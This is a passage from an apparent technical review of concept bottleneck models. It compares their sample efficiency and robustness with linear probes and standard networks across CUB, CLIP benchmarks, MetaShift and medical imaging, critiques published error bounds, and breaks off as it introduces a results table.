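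*Concepts from Representations* (Gong, Zhang and Dou, 2026) reports that this zero-shot accuracy averages 69.69% on the same 11 datasets and with the same version of CLIP that Yang and colleagues used for their main table. The GPT-3 bottleneck averages less with one image per class (63.35%) or two (68.10%). With four images it is more accurate than zero-shot CLIP, but by then the linear probe is more accurate than the bottleneck. On these averages, the 2022 bottleneck is not the most accurate choice at any sample size. Accuracy without training images rises to 71.65% when CLIP uses class descriptions written by a language model as well as the class names.

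The comparison is slightly unfair to the bottleneck because Yang and colleagues deliberately removed the class names to force the model to rely on describable properties. Individual datasets may also differ from the average. Still, the comparison changes what the one-image result means. The bottleneck beat a black box that had no access to language, while using less language information than the same backbone can use.

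Gong and colleagues built a bottleneck that keeps this ability. They extracted concepts from CLIP's own image features, had a multimodal language model name them, and rebuilt each image's features as a weighted sum of a few concept vectors. The final layer starts from the text vectors of the class names. With no training images, this bottleneck averages 69.73% accuracy, practically the same as CLIP itself, so it keeps the benefit of the class names, but the concepts don't add to it.

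### Where the advantage ends

With full training sets, recent results mostly favour the linear probe. *V2C-CBM* (2025) reports accuracy for both the GPT-3 bottleneck and the probe on ten of the 11 datasets, and the probe is ahead on nine, by up to 4.6 points on textures. On ImageNet the bottleneck leads by 0.1 points, which is about the variation between runs. The newer bottleneck of Gong and colleagues comes closer to the probe, averaging 86.97% against 87.38%, and is more accurate on ImageNet and CUB.

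*Concept-wise Attention for Fine-grained Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) is the one clear exception. It reports a bottleneck model that beats a linear probe with 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 images per class, and with all the data, in tests on eight datasets. The model also beats a probe with a lightly fine-tuned backbone, a stronger baseline than most papers use. With full data it reaches 89.13% on CUB, compared with 84.25% for the best earlier bottleneck model in its comparison. As the title indicates, the model computes attention separately for each concept, which a linear probe does not do. The result shows that a bottleneck model need not fall behind as data grow, but it doesn't show that concepts are the reason. Testing that would require giving a black-box model the same kind of attention.

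| Task | Source of concepts | Opponent | Where the advantage ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knee X-rays | Radiologists | Standard model | Not within 21,340 X-rays |
| CUB, joint model | Crowd workers | Standard model | Before 30 photographs per species |
| CUB, food and textures | GPT-4 | Linear probe | About 10 images per class |
| Average of 11 datasets | GPT-3 | Linear probe | Between 2 and 4 images per class |
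| Eight datasets, concept-wise attention | Not comparable | Linear probe, also fine-tuned | Not within the full training sets |

The results vary partly because the baselines differ. Yang and colleagues tuned the regularization penalty of their probe, while Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar mention no such tuning, which may be why their bottleneck model stayed ahead of its baseline up to larger training sets.

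The crossover also appears without a concept layer. *ProAPO* (2025) searches for better written descriptions of each class, which CLIP then matches to images. CoOp instead tunes the numerical input to CLIP's text encoder directly and doesn't have to produce readable text. On average over 11 datasets, the written descriptions are more accurate with one image per class (64.6% against 59.6%) and with two (65.0% against 62.3%). CoOp is more accurate with four (66.8% against 65.4%) and with 16 (73.4% against 66.1%).

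*ProAPO* also measured the highest accuracy its descriptions could reach by searching for the best ones directly on the test set, which no fair method could do. This gave 67.2%, which CoOp passes with eight images per class. From one image per class to 16, the descriptions improved by only 1.5 points because they had started close to their ceiling, while CoOp improved by almost 14. These results illustrate the tradeoff between estimation and approximation error: restricting the classifier to words let it work with few images but limited how much it could gain from more.

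## Why a bottleneck can need fewer examples: two error calculations

For linear models, the estimation error can be calculated instead of measured. Koh and colleagues calculated it for noisy answers and many examples, while Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar calculated it for noise-free answers and fewer examples than input features. Concepts can help in both cases, but for different reasons.

### Noisy answers

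In the first calculation, an input x consists of d numbers, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance s_X. The k concepts and the answer are

c = xB + concept noise

y = cb + answer noise

The noise in each concept has variance s_C, and the noise in the answer has variance s_Y. B is a d × k table of weights, and b is a list of k weights. Koh and colleagues fix the scale by giving b and each column of B length 1, and they make the columns of B perpendicular to each other.

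Concept noise here means the part of a concept that the input doesn't reveal, not labelling mistakes. This part still affects the answer. For example, if an X-ray is too blurred to show the size of a bone spur, that size still counts towards the grade.

The standard model skips the concepts and estimates d weights directly from inputs and answers. From its point of view, the answer is x(Bb) plus noise of variance s_C + s_Y. Even a model that knew the true weights would have that much squared error. What estimation adds on top is the excess error, and with many examples it is approximately

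d(s_C + s_Y) / n

Each estimated weight adds the noise variance divided by n, and there are d weights.

The independent bottleneck model runs two regressions, one from inputs to concepts and one from true concepts to answers. Call the estimates B̂ and b̂. The model's overall weights are their product, and the error in that product has three parts:

B̂b̂ − Bb = (B̂ − B)b + B(b̂ − b) + (B̂ − B)(b̂ − b)

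The first part comes from predicting the concepts imperfectly. Although B has d × k entries, the final prediction depends only on the combination of its columns weighted by b, which has d entries. Because b has length 1, the noise in that combination has variance s_C, so this part adds d·s_C/n to the squared error.

The second part of the error comes from estimating b, the k weights that relate the concepts to the answer. Only the answer noise affects this estimate, so this part is at most k·s_Y/n. Its exact value is that bound multiplied by s_X/(s_X + s_C), because the true concepts in the training data vary more than the predicted concepts the model uses later, which makes b easier to estimate.

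The third part is the product of two small errors. It shrinks with the square of n and drops out when n is large. (The finite-sample formula that Koh and colleagues give for it appears to lack a factor k, which makes no difference to the limit.)

Dividing the bottleneck model's excess error by the standard model's gives, as n grows,

ratio = [(k/d) · s_Y · s_X/(s_X + s_C) + s_C] / (s_Y + s_C) ≤ [(k/d) · s_Y + s_C] / (s_Y + s_C)

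The bottleneck model's error is lower than the standard model's by at least (d − k)·s_Y/n. Answer noise affects d weights in the standard model but only k in the bottleneck model, while concept noise adds the same error to both. So concept labels help most when the answers are noisy and the concepts are few and easy to predict from the input.

With 100 input features, 10 concepts, s_C = 0.1 and s_Y = 1, the bound is (0.1 + 0.1)/1.1 = 0.18. Swapping the two noise levels raises it to (0.01 + 1)/1.1 = 0.92. Because excess error falls in proportion to 1/n, a ratio of 0.18 means the bottleneck model needs about 18% as many examples to reach the same excess error.

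A large reduction in excess error can be a small reduction in total error. With 1,000 examples and the first pair of noise levels, the standard model's squared error is about 1.1 + 0.11 = 1.21, and the bottleneck model's is at most about 1.1 + 0.02 = 1.12. The excess error is 82% lower, but the total error is only 7% lower. With 10,000 examples, the total errors differ by less than 1%.

### What the first calculation assumes

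Koh and colleagues give each regression its own n examples, so the bottleneck model gets 2n in total. If only n examples are available and each regression gets half, both of the bottleneck model's errors double, and so does the ratio. In the two cases above, the ratio rises to 0.36 and 1.84, so the bottleneck model is less accurate in the second. With one concept for every ten features, a bottleneck model trained on split data is still sure to be more accurate if the concept noise is below 80% of the answer noise.

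Nobody would normally split the data, because every X-ray comes with both its concepts and its grade. When both regressions use the same n examples, the ratio returns to its original value, so the saving doesn't require extra examples. The errors in B̂ depend on the concept noise, the errors in b̂ depend on the answer noise, and the two kinds of noise are independent, so their contributions add. Statisticians use the same rule in mediation analysis, which studies how much of one variable's effect on another passes through a third. *A cautionary note on the power of the test for the indirect effect in mediation analysis* gives the variance of the estimated product of two effects a and b as b²Var(â) + a²Var(b̂), with both regressions fitted on one sample. The second regression there also includes the input, which changes the value of Var(b̂), but the two terms still add.

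Sequential training, which fits the second regression on predicted concepts, has a limiting ratio equal to the upper bound, so independent training is slightly better in this linear setting. On the knee X-rays, the sequential model did better, although the independent model's results varied a lot between runs. One difference is that the X-ray models used a non-linear f. A linear f can use the average value of an uncertain concept and still give the right answer on average, but this is not true of a non-linear f.

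The most important assumption is that the input affects the answer only through the concepts. Suppose instead that the answer also depends on something else in the input, which adds 0.01 to its variance. In the example with noisy answers, that is about half a percent of the answer's total variance. The bottleneck model then has an extra error of 0.01 that more data can't remove, while its error from limited data is about 90/n lower than the standard model's. The two amounts are equal at around 9,000 examples, and beyond that the standard model is more accurate.

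Koh and colleagues offered the calculation as a sketch of a possible explanation for their X-ray result, but it fits that result poorly. The saving is proportional to s_Y, the noise that remains in the answer once the true concepts are known. This noise is probably small for knee grades, which the findings nearly determine. The concepts, however, were hard to predict. Scaled to a standard deviation of 1, they had an average error of about 0.53, which leaves more than a quarter of their variance unexplained. Some of that is estimation error, but if most of it is noise, s_C is larger than s_Y and the ratio is close to 1. The formula then gives little reason to expect the sequential model to match the standard model with a quarter of the X-rays, so the explanation probably lies in something that a linear model leaves out.

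The bird result fits the formula better. The voted CUB concepts determine the species, so s_Y is zero and the formula gives no saving. The match is only rough, because species classification isn't linear regression.

### Fewer examples than features

The second calculation is about models built on CLIP. The input x is now CLIP's vector of d features for an image, and each concept is a direction in that space. The answer is a linear function of the features, y = w·x, with no noise. The features vary equally in every direction, as they would under a standard normal distribution.

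With n examples and n smaller than d, infinitely many weight vectors fit the training data perfectly. The standard choice is the shortest one. It recovers only the part of w that lies in the n directions spanned by the training examples. If w has length 1, those directions contain on average n/d of its squared length, so the baseline's expected squared error is

R_b = 1 − n/d

With 512 features and 200 examples, R_b is 0.61. A model that always answers zero has an error of 1.

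A list of k concepts spans k of the d directions. Let ε be the share of w's squared length that lies outside them, which is what the concepts miss. Theorem 1 of Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar then gives the concept model's error as

R_C = [1 − n(d − k)/((d + 2)(d − 1))] · R_b + n[1/d + (d − n)/((d + 2)(d − 1))] · ε

The first term reflects the benefit of having fewer dimensions. The bracket is below 1 whenever k is smaller than d, and it falls as k gets smaller. The second term reflects the added error from information the concepts leave out, and its coefficient grows with n.

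For 512 features, 50 concepts and 200 examples, the first bracket is 0.648 and the coefficient of ε is 0.628. If the concepts miss none of the target's squared weight (ε = 0), the error is 0.648 × 0.61, or about 0.395, compared with 0.61 for the baseline. The advantage disappears at ε = 0.34, where 0.628 · ε equals the 0.214 difference between the two errors. So the bottleneck beats the baseline only if the 50 concepts, about one tenth of the dimensions, hold more than about two thirds of the target's squared weight.

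This condition is demanding, and having few concepts doesn't help by itself. Fifty directions picked at random would miss about 90% of the weight on average, and the formula then gives an error of 0.96, barely better than always answering zero. In *Two models of double descent for weak features*, Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019) found that when they added features in random order, the error rose until the number of features reached the number of examples. When they added the most useful features first, the lowest error came with fewer features than examples. A good concept list has to resemble this second kind of selection, and the formula doesn't show how to find one.

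### The model that the formula describes

In their experiments, Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar fitted a regression to the concept scores. Their theorem describes a different model.

If X is the matrix of training inputs and C is the matrix of concept directions, then CX contains the concept scores. The regression weights are Y(CX)†, where † marks the pseudoinverse, a generalised inverse that gives the shortest least-squares solution. The proof replaces (CX)† with X†C†. The equivalent substitution is always valid for ordinary inverses, but for pseudoinverses it is valid only in special cases. It does not generally hold when there are few concepts and fewer examples than features.

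After the replacement, the weights become the baseline's weights, YX†, multiplied by a projection onto the concept directions. So the formula gives the error of a linear probe trained on CLIP's raw features, after removing the part of its weights that lies outside the concept directions. The formula is correct for that model. Its proof follows one in *Transfer Learning with Kernel Methods* (2022), which derives the error of a "projected predictor" that also combines two linear stages.

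The projected model's error of 0.395 is higher than it needs to be. With 200 examples and 512 features, the baseline's weights are on average only 39% of their correct size. Projection removes most of the random scatter around that average but doesn't correct the shrinkage, which alone accounts for 0.37 of the error.

Refitting removes the shrinkage. With 50 concepts, 200 examples and no noise, a regression on the concept scores has more equations than unknowns, so if the concepts miss nothing it finds the exact weights and has no error. If they do miss something, the exact result of Belkin and colleagues for a regression on k of d features applies when n is at least k + 2:

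R_refit = (ε + s) · [1 + k/(n − k − 1)]

where s is the variance of any noise in the answers. Here s is zero and the bracket is 199/149 = 1.34. The refitted model does better than the baseline until ε reaches about 46%, compared with 34% for the projected model.

The table compares the two models at several sample sizes, again with 512 features, 50 perpendicular concept directions and no noise. "Break-even" is the share of squared weight that the concepts can miss before the baseline becomes more accurate.

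| Examples | Baseline error | Projected, nothing missed | Projected, break-even | Refitted, nothing missed | Refitted, break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 44% | 0.60 | 33% |
| 50 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 43% | 0 | 0% |
| 100 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 40% | 0 | 40% |
| 200 | 0.61 | 0.395 | 34% | 0 | 46% |
| 400 | 0.22 | 0.06 | 16% | 0 | 19% |

For the projected model, the break-even point falls steadily as the number of examples grows. It falls less regularly for the refitted model. With 50 examples and 50 concepts, any missed weight makes the refitted model's expected error infinite, because the regression fits every training answer exactly and needs extreme weights to do so. The theorem for the projected model doesn't show this effect.

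### Short and long lists again

The difference between the two models also matters for the CIFAR-10 experiment, in which short concept lists did better with few images and long lists did better with many. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar use Theorem 1 to argue that, as n approaches zero, the coefficient of ε becomes negligible and only the term that favours short lists remains. But that term also has a factor of n, so both terms vanish together and the balance between them hardly changes.

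The threshold for adding concepts changes little with the number of examples. According to the theorem, going from 20 concepts to 50 is worthwhile if the extra 30 capture more than 2.9% of the squared weight when there are 20 examples, and more than 2.2% when there are 200. The preferred number of concepts would differ between those sample sizes only if the extra 30 captured between 2.2% and 2.9%.

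The refitted formula gives a much larger effect. With 100 examples, the multiplier on what the concepts miss is 1.25 for 20 concepts and 2.02 for 50, so the longer list has to miss at least 38% less than the shorter one to be worth using. With 1,000 examples, the multipliers are 1.02 and 1.05, and missing 3% less is enough. The experiment has the same pattern, which arises because each extra weight needs data. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar's general advice, to drop weak concepts more readily when examples are scarce, still holds after the correction and is better justified.

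Noise in the answers connects the two calculations. Suppose there are 400 examples and noise adds 0.1 to the variance of each answer. The baseline's error, including the noise, rises from 0.22 to 0.68, because 400 examples is close enough to 512 features for the noise to distort the weights badly. A refitted model with 50 complete concepts has an error of 0.11. The break-even point moves from 19% to 49%.

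But most of the baseline's extra error near 512 examples is avoidable. Belkin and colleagues note that, in related work, a well-chosen penalty on large weights removes the peak in the error curve. Both calculations use a baseline without this penalty, so they overstate the gain over a carefully tuned linear probe.

### Deep networks and wrong labels

Both calculations take the input features as fixed. This is reasonable for a linear layer on top of frozen CLIP, although real CLIP features don't vary equally in all directions, and missing a high-variance direction adds more error than ε implies. The assumption fits the 2020 models poorly, because Koh and colleagues fine-tuned the last 12 convolutional layers of the X-ray network and the whole bird network. There is no obvious value of d for the formula, and a limit for large n is a poor guide to a network with millions of weights trained on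 21,340 X-rays. Fine-tuning also lets the concept labels help in another way, by changing the features themselves.

Theory for more general models exists, but it compares bottleneck models with each other rather than with black boxes. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025), for example, compares one bottleneck model with a more constrained one, using a standard bound on test error that can get tighter as the class of models gets smaller. It notes that a tighter bound alone doesn't guarantee better accuracy. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) derives a bound for its own design and compares it with the bound for an ordinary bottleneck model.

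Hayashi and Sawada (2023), in *Bayesian Generalization Error in Linear Neural Networks with Concept Bottleneck Structure*, include both the standard and multitask models. They wrote that the least-squares calculation of 2020 was the only earlier analysis of how well bottleneck models generalise. Their networks are still linear, but they have a middle layer and learn both stages jointly by Bayesian inference. In such a network, the expected error falls roughly as a constant divided by n. If the data can determine a model's weights, the constant is half the number of weights. The data can't determine the weights of a standard network with a middle layer, because many pairs of weight matrices have the same product. Concept labels remove this freedom by fixing what the middle layer must compute.

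Hayashi and Sawada find that a bottleneck model's error differs drastically from a standard network's, while a multitask model's does not. But their error for the bottleneck model includes error on both the concepts and the answer, so the result doesn't show which network answers more accurately.

Wrong concept labels are a separate problem. If annotators add random mistakes of variance 0.1 to each concept label in the first calculation (100 features, 10 concepts, s_X = 1, s_C = 0.1 and s_Y = 1), independent training makes f give every concept about 8% too little weight. This adds roughly 0.007 to the squared error however many examples there are, and the standard model becomes more accurate at around 12,000 examples. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar discuss the same shrinkage for noisy concept scores and add that an error in one concept also distorts the weights of the others, but their theorem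 assumes exact scores. Sequential training avoids this permanent error in the linear case here, because g averages out the random mistakes before f is fitted.

The voted labels for birds and the filled-in zeros for knees contain mistakes that depend on the answer. These mistakes don't average out, and neither formula describes their effect.

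## The case for concepts when backgrounds and other misleading cues change

Both error calculations assume that a model is used on the same kind of data it was trained on. They do not cover spurious correlations, links between a cue and the answer that hold in the training data but not in use. Training on more photographs of the same kind will not correct a network that relies on such a link, but a bottleneck model may rely on it less.

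Wang and colleagues found a similar effect with birds. When they removed misleading noise from the test photographs, the bottleneck model became more accurate than the standard model. Their test is newer and less severe than the best-known one.

### Birds on the wrong backgrounds

Koh and colleagues built a dataset called TravelingBirds from the CUB photographs. Using the outlines that come with CUB, they cut each bird out of its photograph and pasted it onto a picture from Places, a large collection of scenes. In the training set, each species had its own randomly chosen type of scene. Every black-billed cuckoo, for example, appeared on a forest path. For the test set they shuffled the pairs, so the cuckoos appeared in coffee shops. The background then misleads a model that learned to use it, because the forest path now goes with some other species.

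An earlier dataset, Waterbirds, is a milder version of TravelingBirds. It has only two classes, landbirds and waterbirds, and only land and water backgrounds. TravelingBirds keeps all 200 species and changes every pairing of species and background.

The table compares the species errors on TravelingBirds with those on ordinary CUB photographs.

| Model | Species error, ordinary CUB | Species error, TravelingBirds | Margin, TravelingBirds | Concept error, TravelingBirds |
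|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 0.175 | 0.627 | ±0.013 | – |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.199 | 0.482 | ±0.018 | 0.069 |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.243 | 0.496 | ±0.009 | 0.072 |
| Independent bottleneck | 0.240 | 0.482 | ±0.008 | 0.072 |

The bottleneck models made 13 to 15 fewer errors per 100 photographs than the standard model, a difference far outside the margins of error. They still misnamed nearly half the birds, so the experiment shows that they are less fragile than the standard model, but not that they are robust.

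Part of the rise in error may come from pasting the birds rather than from shuffling the backgrounds. Koh and colleagues report no errors for pasted birds on their training backgrounds, so we can't separate the two effects. They also left out of this test the multitask model, which had the lowest error on ordinary CUB, so we can't tell whether the labels or the bottleneck made the difference.

The joint model was four points more accurate than the independent one on ordinary photographs, but the two tied on TravelingBirds. Some of the adjustments that joint training made to the concept scores probably relied on the training backgrounds.

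The concept errors are also worse than they look. An error of 0.07 over 112 concepts is about eight wrong concepts per photograph, twice as many as on ordinary CUB. Koh and colleagues report that absent concepts outnumber present ones by about nine to one on average, so a model that always answered "absent" would be wrong only about 10% of the time. Compared with that baseline, the concept predictions had lost much of their value, which probably explains most of the remaining species errors.

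### Why a shared concept is harder to confuse with a background

Koh and colleagues attribute this result to many species sharing each concept. Black wings, for example, occur in several species, so they appear against several types of background, and no single type predicts them well.

Suppose that 20 of the 200 species have black wings, that all species have equally many photographs, and that in training all crows, and only crows, appear on a forest path. The correlation between "forest path" and "crow" is then 1, but the correlation between "forest path" and "black wings" is only 0.21, because 95% of the black-winged birds appear in front of something else. To predict black wings from backgrounds, a network would have to learn an arbitrary list of 20 scene types, whereas looking at the wing works for all 20 species.

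The protection grows with the number of species that share a concept:

| Species with the concept (of 200) | Correlation between one such species' scene and the concept |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.31 |
| 20 | 0.21 |
| 100 | 0.07 |

Every concept on the CUB list occurs in at least ten species, so no scene in TravelingBirds has a correlation above 0.31 with any concept. A concept that only one species has would offer no protection against misleading backgrounds, which is one reason an arbitrary list of concepts won't necessarily make a model more robust.

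Concept supervision makes the shortcut less direct and harder to use, but does not remove it. In the training set, the scene determines the species, and the species determines all 112 voted concept labels, so the scene determines every concept label too. A large enough network could memorise the 200 scene types and the concepts that go with each. The doubled concept error suggests that g learned part of this shortcut.

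With only two classes, sharing concepts between classes helps much less. Suppose all the dogs in a training set are outdoors and all the cats indoors, in equal numbers, and that 60% of the dogs and 5% of the cats have floppy ears. The correlation between "outdoors" and "floppy ears" is then 0.59. Any concept that helps to tell cats from dogs is also correlated with the background. A bottleneck model can still be more robust here, because it may have learned to recognise floppy ears from other data. This applies to models built on CLIP, which was trained on images and text before the cat and dog images were collected.

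### A theorem about misleading cues

Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar analyse this case in the same linear setting as their theorem on small samples. Each concept c and each misleading cue z, such as "outdoors", is a direction in CLIP's feature space. A model that regresses the answer on a concept but leaves out the misleading cue, or confounder, gives the concept the wrong weight.

The arithmetic is the same as in the linear example from Wang and colleagues. Let s be the concept score of an image and u the strength of the cue, both with mean 0 and variance 1, and let ρ be their correlation in the training data. If y = a·s + b·u + noise, a regression on s alone gives s the weight a + bρ instead of a. The extra weight was useful in the earlier example as long as the correlation held, but here it adds error because the correlation no longer holds at test time.

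Theorem 2 of Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar states that, for a concept c and confounders z₁ to z_k,

‖bias‖² ∝ ⟨c, z₁⟩² + … + ⟨c, z_k⟩²

where ⟨c, z⟩ is the inner product of the two directions. The weight is unbiased exactly when c is perpendicular to every confounder. In practice, this means choosing concepts whose phrases are unrelated to the misleading cue.

The benefit can be large. Suppose b = 0.5 and the cue no longer matters once the model is deployed, so y = a·s + noise. A linear model that uses both s and u still has a weight of 0.5 on u, which adds 0.25 to its squared error. For a model that uses only s, the added error is (bρ)², which is 0.0025 when ρ is 0.1 and 0.09 when ρ is 0.6.

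The theorem is weaker than it appears. The bias depends on ρ, the correlation between the concept and the cue in the training data, but the proof replaces ρ with the inner product of the two directions. That is correct if the features vary equally in every direction, as Theorem 1 assumes, but in a confounded dataset they don't. If all the dogs are outdoors, "floppy ears" is correlated with "outdoors" in the data, however unrelated the two phrases are. The inner product measures how much the concept score changes when only the background changes. That also matters for robustness, but an inner product of zero does not guarantee an unbiased weight.

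The theorem also covers one concept at a time, whereas a bottleneck model combines many. Suppose two concepts have the directions 0.995e + 0.1z and 0.995e − 0.1z, where z is the cue and e is a direction unrelated to it. Each is nearly perpendicular to the cue, but their difference is 0.2z, so a regression that gives them weights of +5 and −5 recovers the cue completely. Such weights are unlikely when the list of concepts is short or the regression penalizes large weights, but they are more likely with a long list.

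### Cats, dogs and other MetaShift tests

Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar tested the idea on MetaShift, a collection of photographs sorted by what else is in the picture, such as "cat with sink" or "cat with fence". In the first test, a model had to tell cats from dogs after training on images in which most cats were indoors and most dogs were outdoors. Outdoor cats and indoor dogs made up 0%, 1%, 7% or 13% of the 1,700 training images, and the test images had a different mix.

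GPT-4 proposed 25 concepts, all about the animals, such as "floppy ears", "curly tail" and "grooming behavior". A selection step kept those that lowered the estimated error. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar then checked by hand that none of the concepts described the environment. They also measured how similar the concepts were to the words "indoor" and "outdoor" in CLIP's feature space. The average was 0.80, compared with 1.65 among the concepts themselves. They call 0.80 small, but it is about half of 1.65, and the theorem requires zero.

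The bottleneck was more accurate than a linear model on CLIP's raw features, and the gap was larger when the training set had fewer exceptions to the pattern. The same happened when a decision tree or a nearest-neighbour method replaced the linear output layer, so the gain doesn't depend on one kind of classifier.

The hand check gives the bottleneck model information that the raw-feature model didn't get, because someone who removes concepts about the environment has already decided that the environment is the misleading cue. A linear probe could use the same knowledge, for example by removing the "indoor" and "outdoor" directions from CLIP's features before training. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar did not try this, so their experiment can't separate the benefit of concepts from the benefit of knowing which cue to ignore.

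The second test has 12 tasks, made from three pairs of classes with four training sets each. In the cat and dog tasks, the training images show cats on sofas or beds. The dogs are with cabinets or beds in one training set, bags or boxes in another, benches or bikes in a third, and boats or surfboards in the last. All the test images show dogs with shelves. The test images show trucks with airplanes in the bus and truck tasks, and horses in barns in the elephant and horse tasks. The bottleneck was more accurate on all 12 tasks, usually by more than 10 points and once by more than 50.

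Those gaps are hard to interpret because each test set contains only one class. A model that answered "dog" to every image would score 100%. A bottleneck biased towards "dog" would therefore look more robust than a probe biased towards "cat", even if both were equally good at telling the animals apart. Test sets with both animals on shelves would show which model is more robust.

In a third test, Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar trained a bottleneck and a linear probe on 750 images from CIFAR-10 and tested them on ImageNet photographs of the same ten classes. The bottleneck reached 78.8% and the probe 70.4%. Some of this gap probably did not come from the shift, because the bottleneck had the same two advantages as in the earlier CIFAR-10 experiment: the probe was unpenalised, and the concept list drew on extra labelled images. With 750 images, the multiplier on the noise in the formula for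 refitted models is 3.2 for 512 features and 1.07 for 50 concepts. The probe might have been several points behind on CIFAR-10 itself, but the paper gives no CIFAR-10 scores for these models.

### Chest X-rays and skin lesions

Medical images are a more serious test because their misleading cues are realistic. In *A Textbook Remedy for Domain Shifts*, Yang, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) built ten datasets that pair each of two diagnoses with one group of patients or images in training, then reverse the pairing in the test set. For example, all training images of one diagnosis might come from a hospital in Barcelona and all those of the other from Vienna, with the hospitals swapped in the test set.

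Five of the datasets contain chest X-rays, with links to the patient's sex, age, race or position during the X-ray, or to the archive that supplied the image. The other five contain pictures of skin lesions, with links to sex, age, skin colour, place on the body or hospital.

Their bottleneck model, KnoBo, gets its concepts from medical literature in several steps:

1. A search engine takes the names of the diagnoses and looks for matching passages in 5.5 million articles from PubMed, a database of medical research.
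2. GPT-4 reads the passages and writes concepts as yes/no questions, such as "Is there ground-glass opacity?"
3. The new concepts become search terms, and the process repeats until there are 150 concepts.
4. A second language model reads the radiologists' reports that accompany a separate collection of 377,110 chest X-rays, and marks whether each concept is present.
5. For each concept, a logistic regression on the image features learns to predict those marks.
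6. A linear layer predicts the diagnosis from the 150 concept probabilities.

No comparable collection of reports exists for skin lesions, so GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, wrote captions for 56,590 pictures.

Only the last layer learns from the confounded dataset, and KnoBo constrains that layer too. A language model decides in advance whether each concept should count for or against each diagnosis, and the training loss includes the term

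(1 / (N·K)) · Σ |tanh(w) − w_prior|

where N is the number of diagnoses, K the number of concepts, w a weight in the layer, and w_prior either +1 or −1. The function tanh squeezes w into the range from −1 to 1. A weight with the expected sign costs less than 1, and a weight with the wrong sign costs between 1 and 2. Suppose that every healthy patient in the training set is old. Signs of disease that become common with age would then count towards "healthy", and this term pushes against that.

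The table shows average accuracy. "Same link" is validation data with the same misleading link as the training data, and "reversed" is the test data. The "no link" columns come from ten other medical datasets with ordinary random splits. All models start from image networks trained on the same medical data.

| Model | X-ray, same link | X-ray, reversed | X-ray, no link | Skin, same link | Skin, reversed | Skin, no link |
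|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned vision transformer | 96.7 | 17.0 | 70.2 | 95.6 | 47.6 | 84.3 |
| Linear probe | 95.2 | 30.7 | 73.8 | 91.9 | 52.1 | 82.8 |
| Black box trained on the concept data | 86.9 | 55.1 | 67.0 | 88.9 | 59.1 | 77.2 |
| Bottleneck, design from *Language in a Bottle* | 93.5 | 34.8 | 72.1 | 89.9 | 51.4 | 80.0 |
| Bottleneck with a bypass | 95.2 | 30.6 | 74.7 | 92.2 | 52.0 | 81.7 |
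| KnoBo | 89.7 | 58.8 | 73.1 | 86.0 | 70.5 | 78.1 |

The gains that Yang and colleagues report, 41.8% for X-rays and 22.9% for skin lesions, are the differences in percentage points between KnoBo and the fine-tuned transformer on the reversed data. (KnoBo's five separate skin scores average 71.9, not the 70.5 in their summary, so the second gain may be 24.3 points.)

Every task has two equally common diagnoses, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. The transformer scored only 17% on X-rays because it had learned the misleading cue, which now indicates the wrong diagnosis. On the dataset that links diagnosis to archive, its accuracy fell from 99.9% to 0.1% because it had learned to recognise the archive and almost nothing about the disease.

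KnoBo's 58.8%, however, is only nine points better than guessing. On three of the five X-ray datasets, it did worse than guessing or barely better: it scored 38.8% when the link was with age, 45.3% when it was with the patient's position and 52.3% when it was with the archive. It did better on the skin lesions, where its lowest score was 58.8%. Its clearest success was on the hospital link, where it scored 77.5% against the transformer's 10.0%.

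KnoBo was more robust but less accurate when the link between cue and label was the same as in training. In that setting, it trailed the transformer by 7.0 points on X-rays and 9.6 points on skin lesions. The lower scores are partly a good sign, because using the cue raises accuracy there. Datasets without a built-in link give a fairer comparison. On those, KnoBo trailed the linear probe by 0.7 points on X-rays and the transformer by 6.2 points on skin lesions. Yang and colleagues attribute the skin-lesion gap to a lack of good data for learning skin concepts.

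A bottleneck alone isn't enough to produce this gain. *Language in a Bottle*, an earlier design by some of the same researchers, chooses its concepts using the confounded training data and scores them with CLIP. On the reversed data it was about as accurate as the linear probe. The bottleneck with a bypass used KnoBo's own list of concepts and was no better than the probe either, probably because the bypass lets the misleading cue affect the prediction directly. But this model also scored its concepts with CLIP instead of the trained concept predictors, which lowers accuracy too. When Yang and colleagues made this one change in KnoBo, its overall X-ray score, which averages confounded and ordinary datasets, fell from 73.7 to 69.9.

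The black box in the third row trained on the same concept data but has no bottleneck. It achieved 38.1 points of KnoBo's 41.8-point gain on the reversed X-rays, and 11.5 points of KnoBo's 22.9-point gain on the skin lesions. This suggests that much of the X-ray gain came from the extra concept-labeled data, in which the misleading link did not have to hold. The bottleneck still helped, especially for skin lesions, and KnoBo kept more of its accuracy on ordinary data.

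The textbooks and articles mattered less than the title implies. When Yang and colleagues asked GPT-4 for concepts without giving it any documents, the average of the same-link and reversed scores was 72.9 on X-rays and 78.4 on skin lesions, compared with 74.3 and 78.3 with PubMed.

### When the concepts carry the misleading cue

A bottleneck model can only be as robust as its list of concepts. If the list includes the background, the model will use it. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (Bénard, Arfib and colleagues, 2026) classifies vehicles, aircraft and boats in satellite pictures. Some cars are only a few pixels wide, so its concept list deliberately describes the surroundings as well as the object. In one example, the surrounding road is one of the two concepts that contribute most to identifying a car. Relying on the road makes sense for most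 cars but would presumably fail for a car on a ferry.

A concept's name can also look harmless while its score tracks something else. Bénard and colleagues trained an ordinary linear bottleneck on satellite images of land, and "streetlights and road signs" counted as evidence for the class "Sea & Lake". Several water concepts counted as evidence for forests, perhaps because forests look blue-green from above. Koh and colleagues note that high concept accuracy doesn't rule this out, because the validation data may contain the same misleading link as the training data.

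Bottleneck models are supposed to make such faults easy to repair, because a person can read the list of weights and delete any concept that shouldn't affect the prediction. Bénard and colleagues tested this on a MetaShift task with five classes, one of which appears alongside different things in training and test. For example, the training pictures of beds mostly include cats, and the test pictures include dogs. They compared a linear bottleneck with their own design, which adds up a separate curve for each concept instead of a straight line. Both used about ten concepts per class. They then set the misleading concepts for the shifted class to zero, without retraining. The table gives the average accuracy over the five classes, in per cent.

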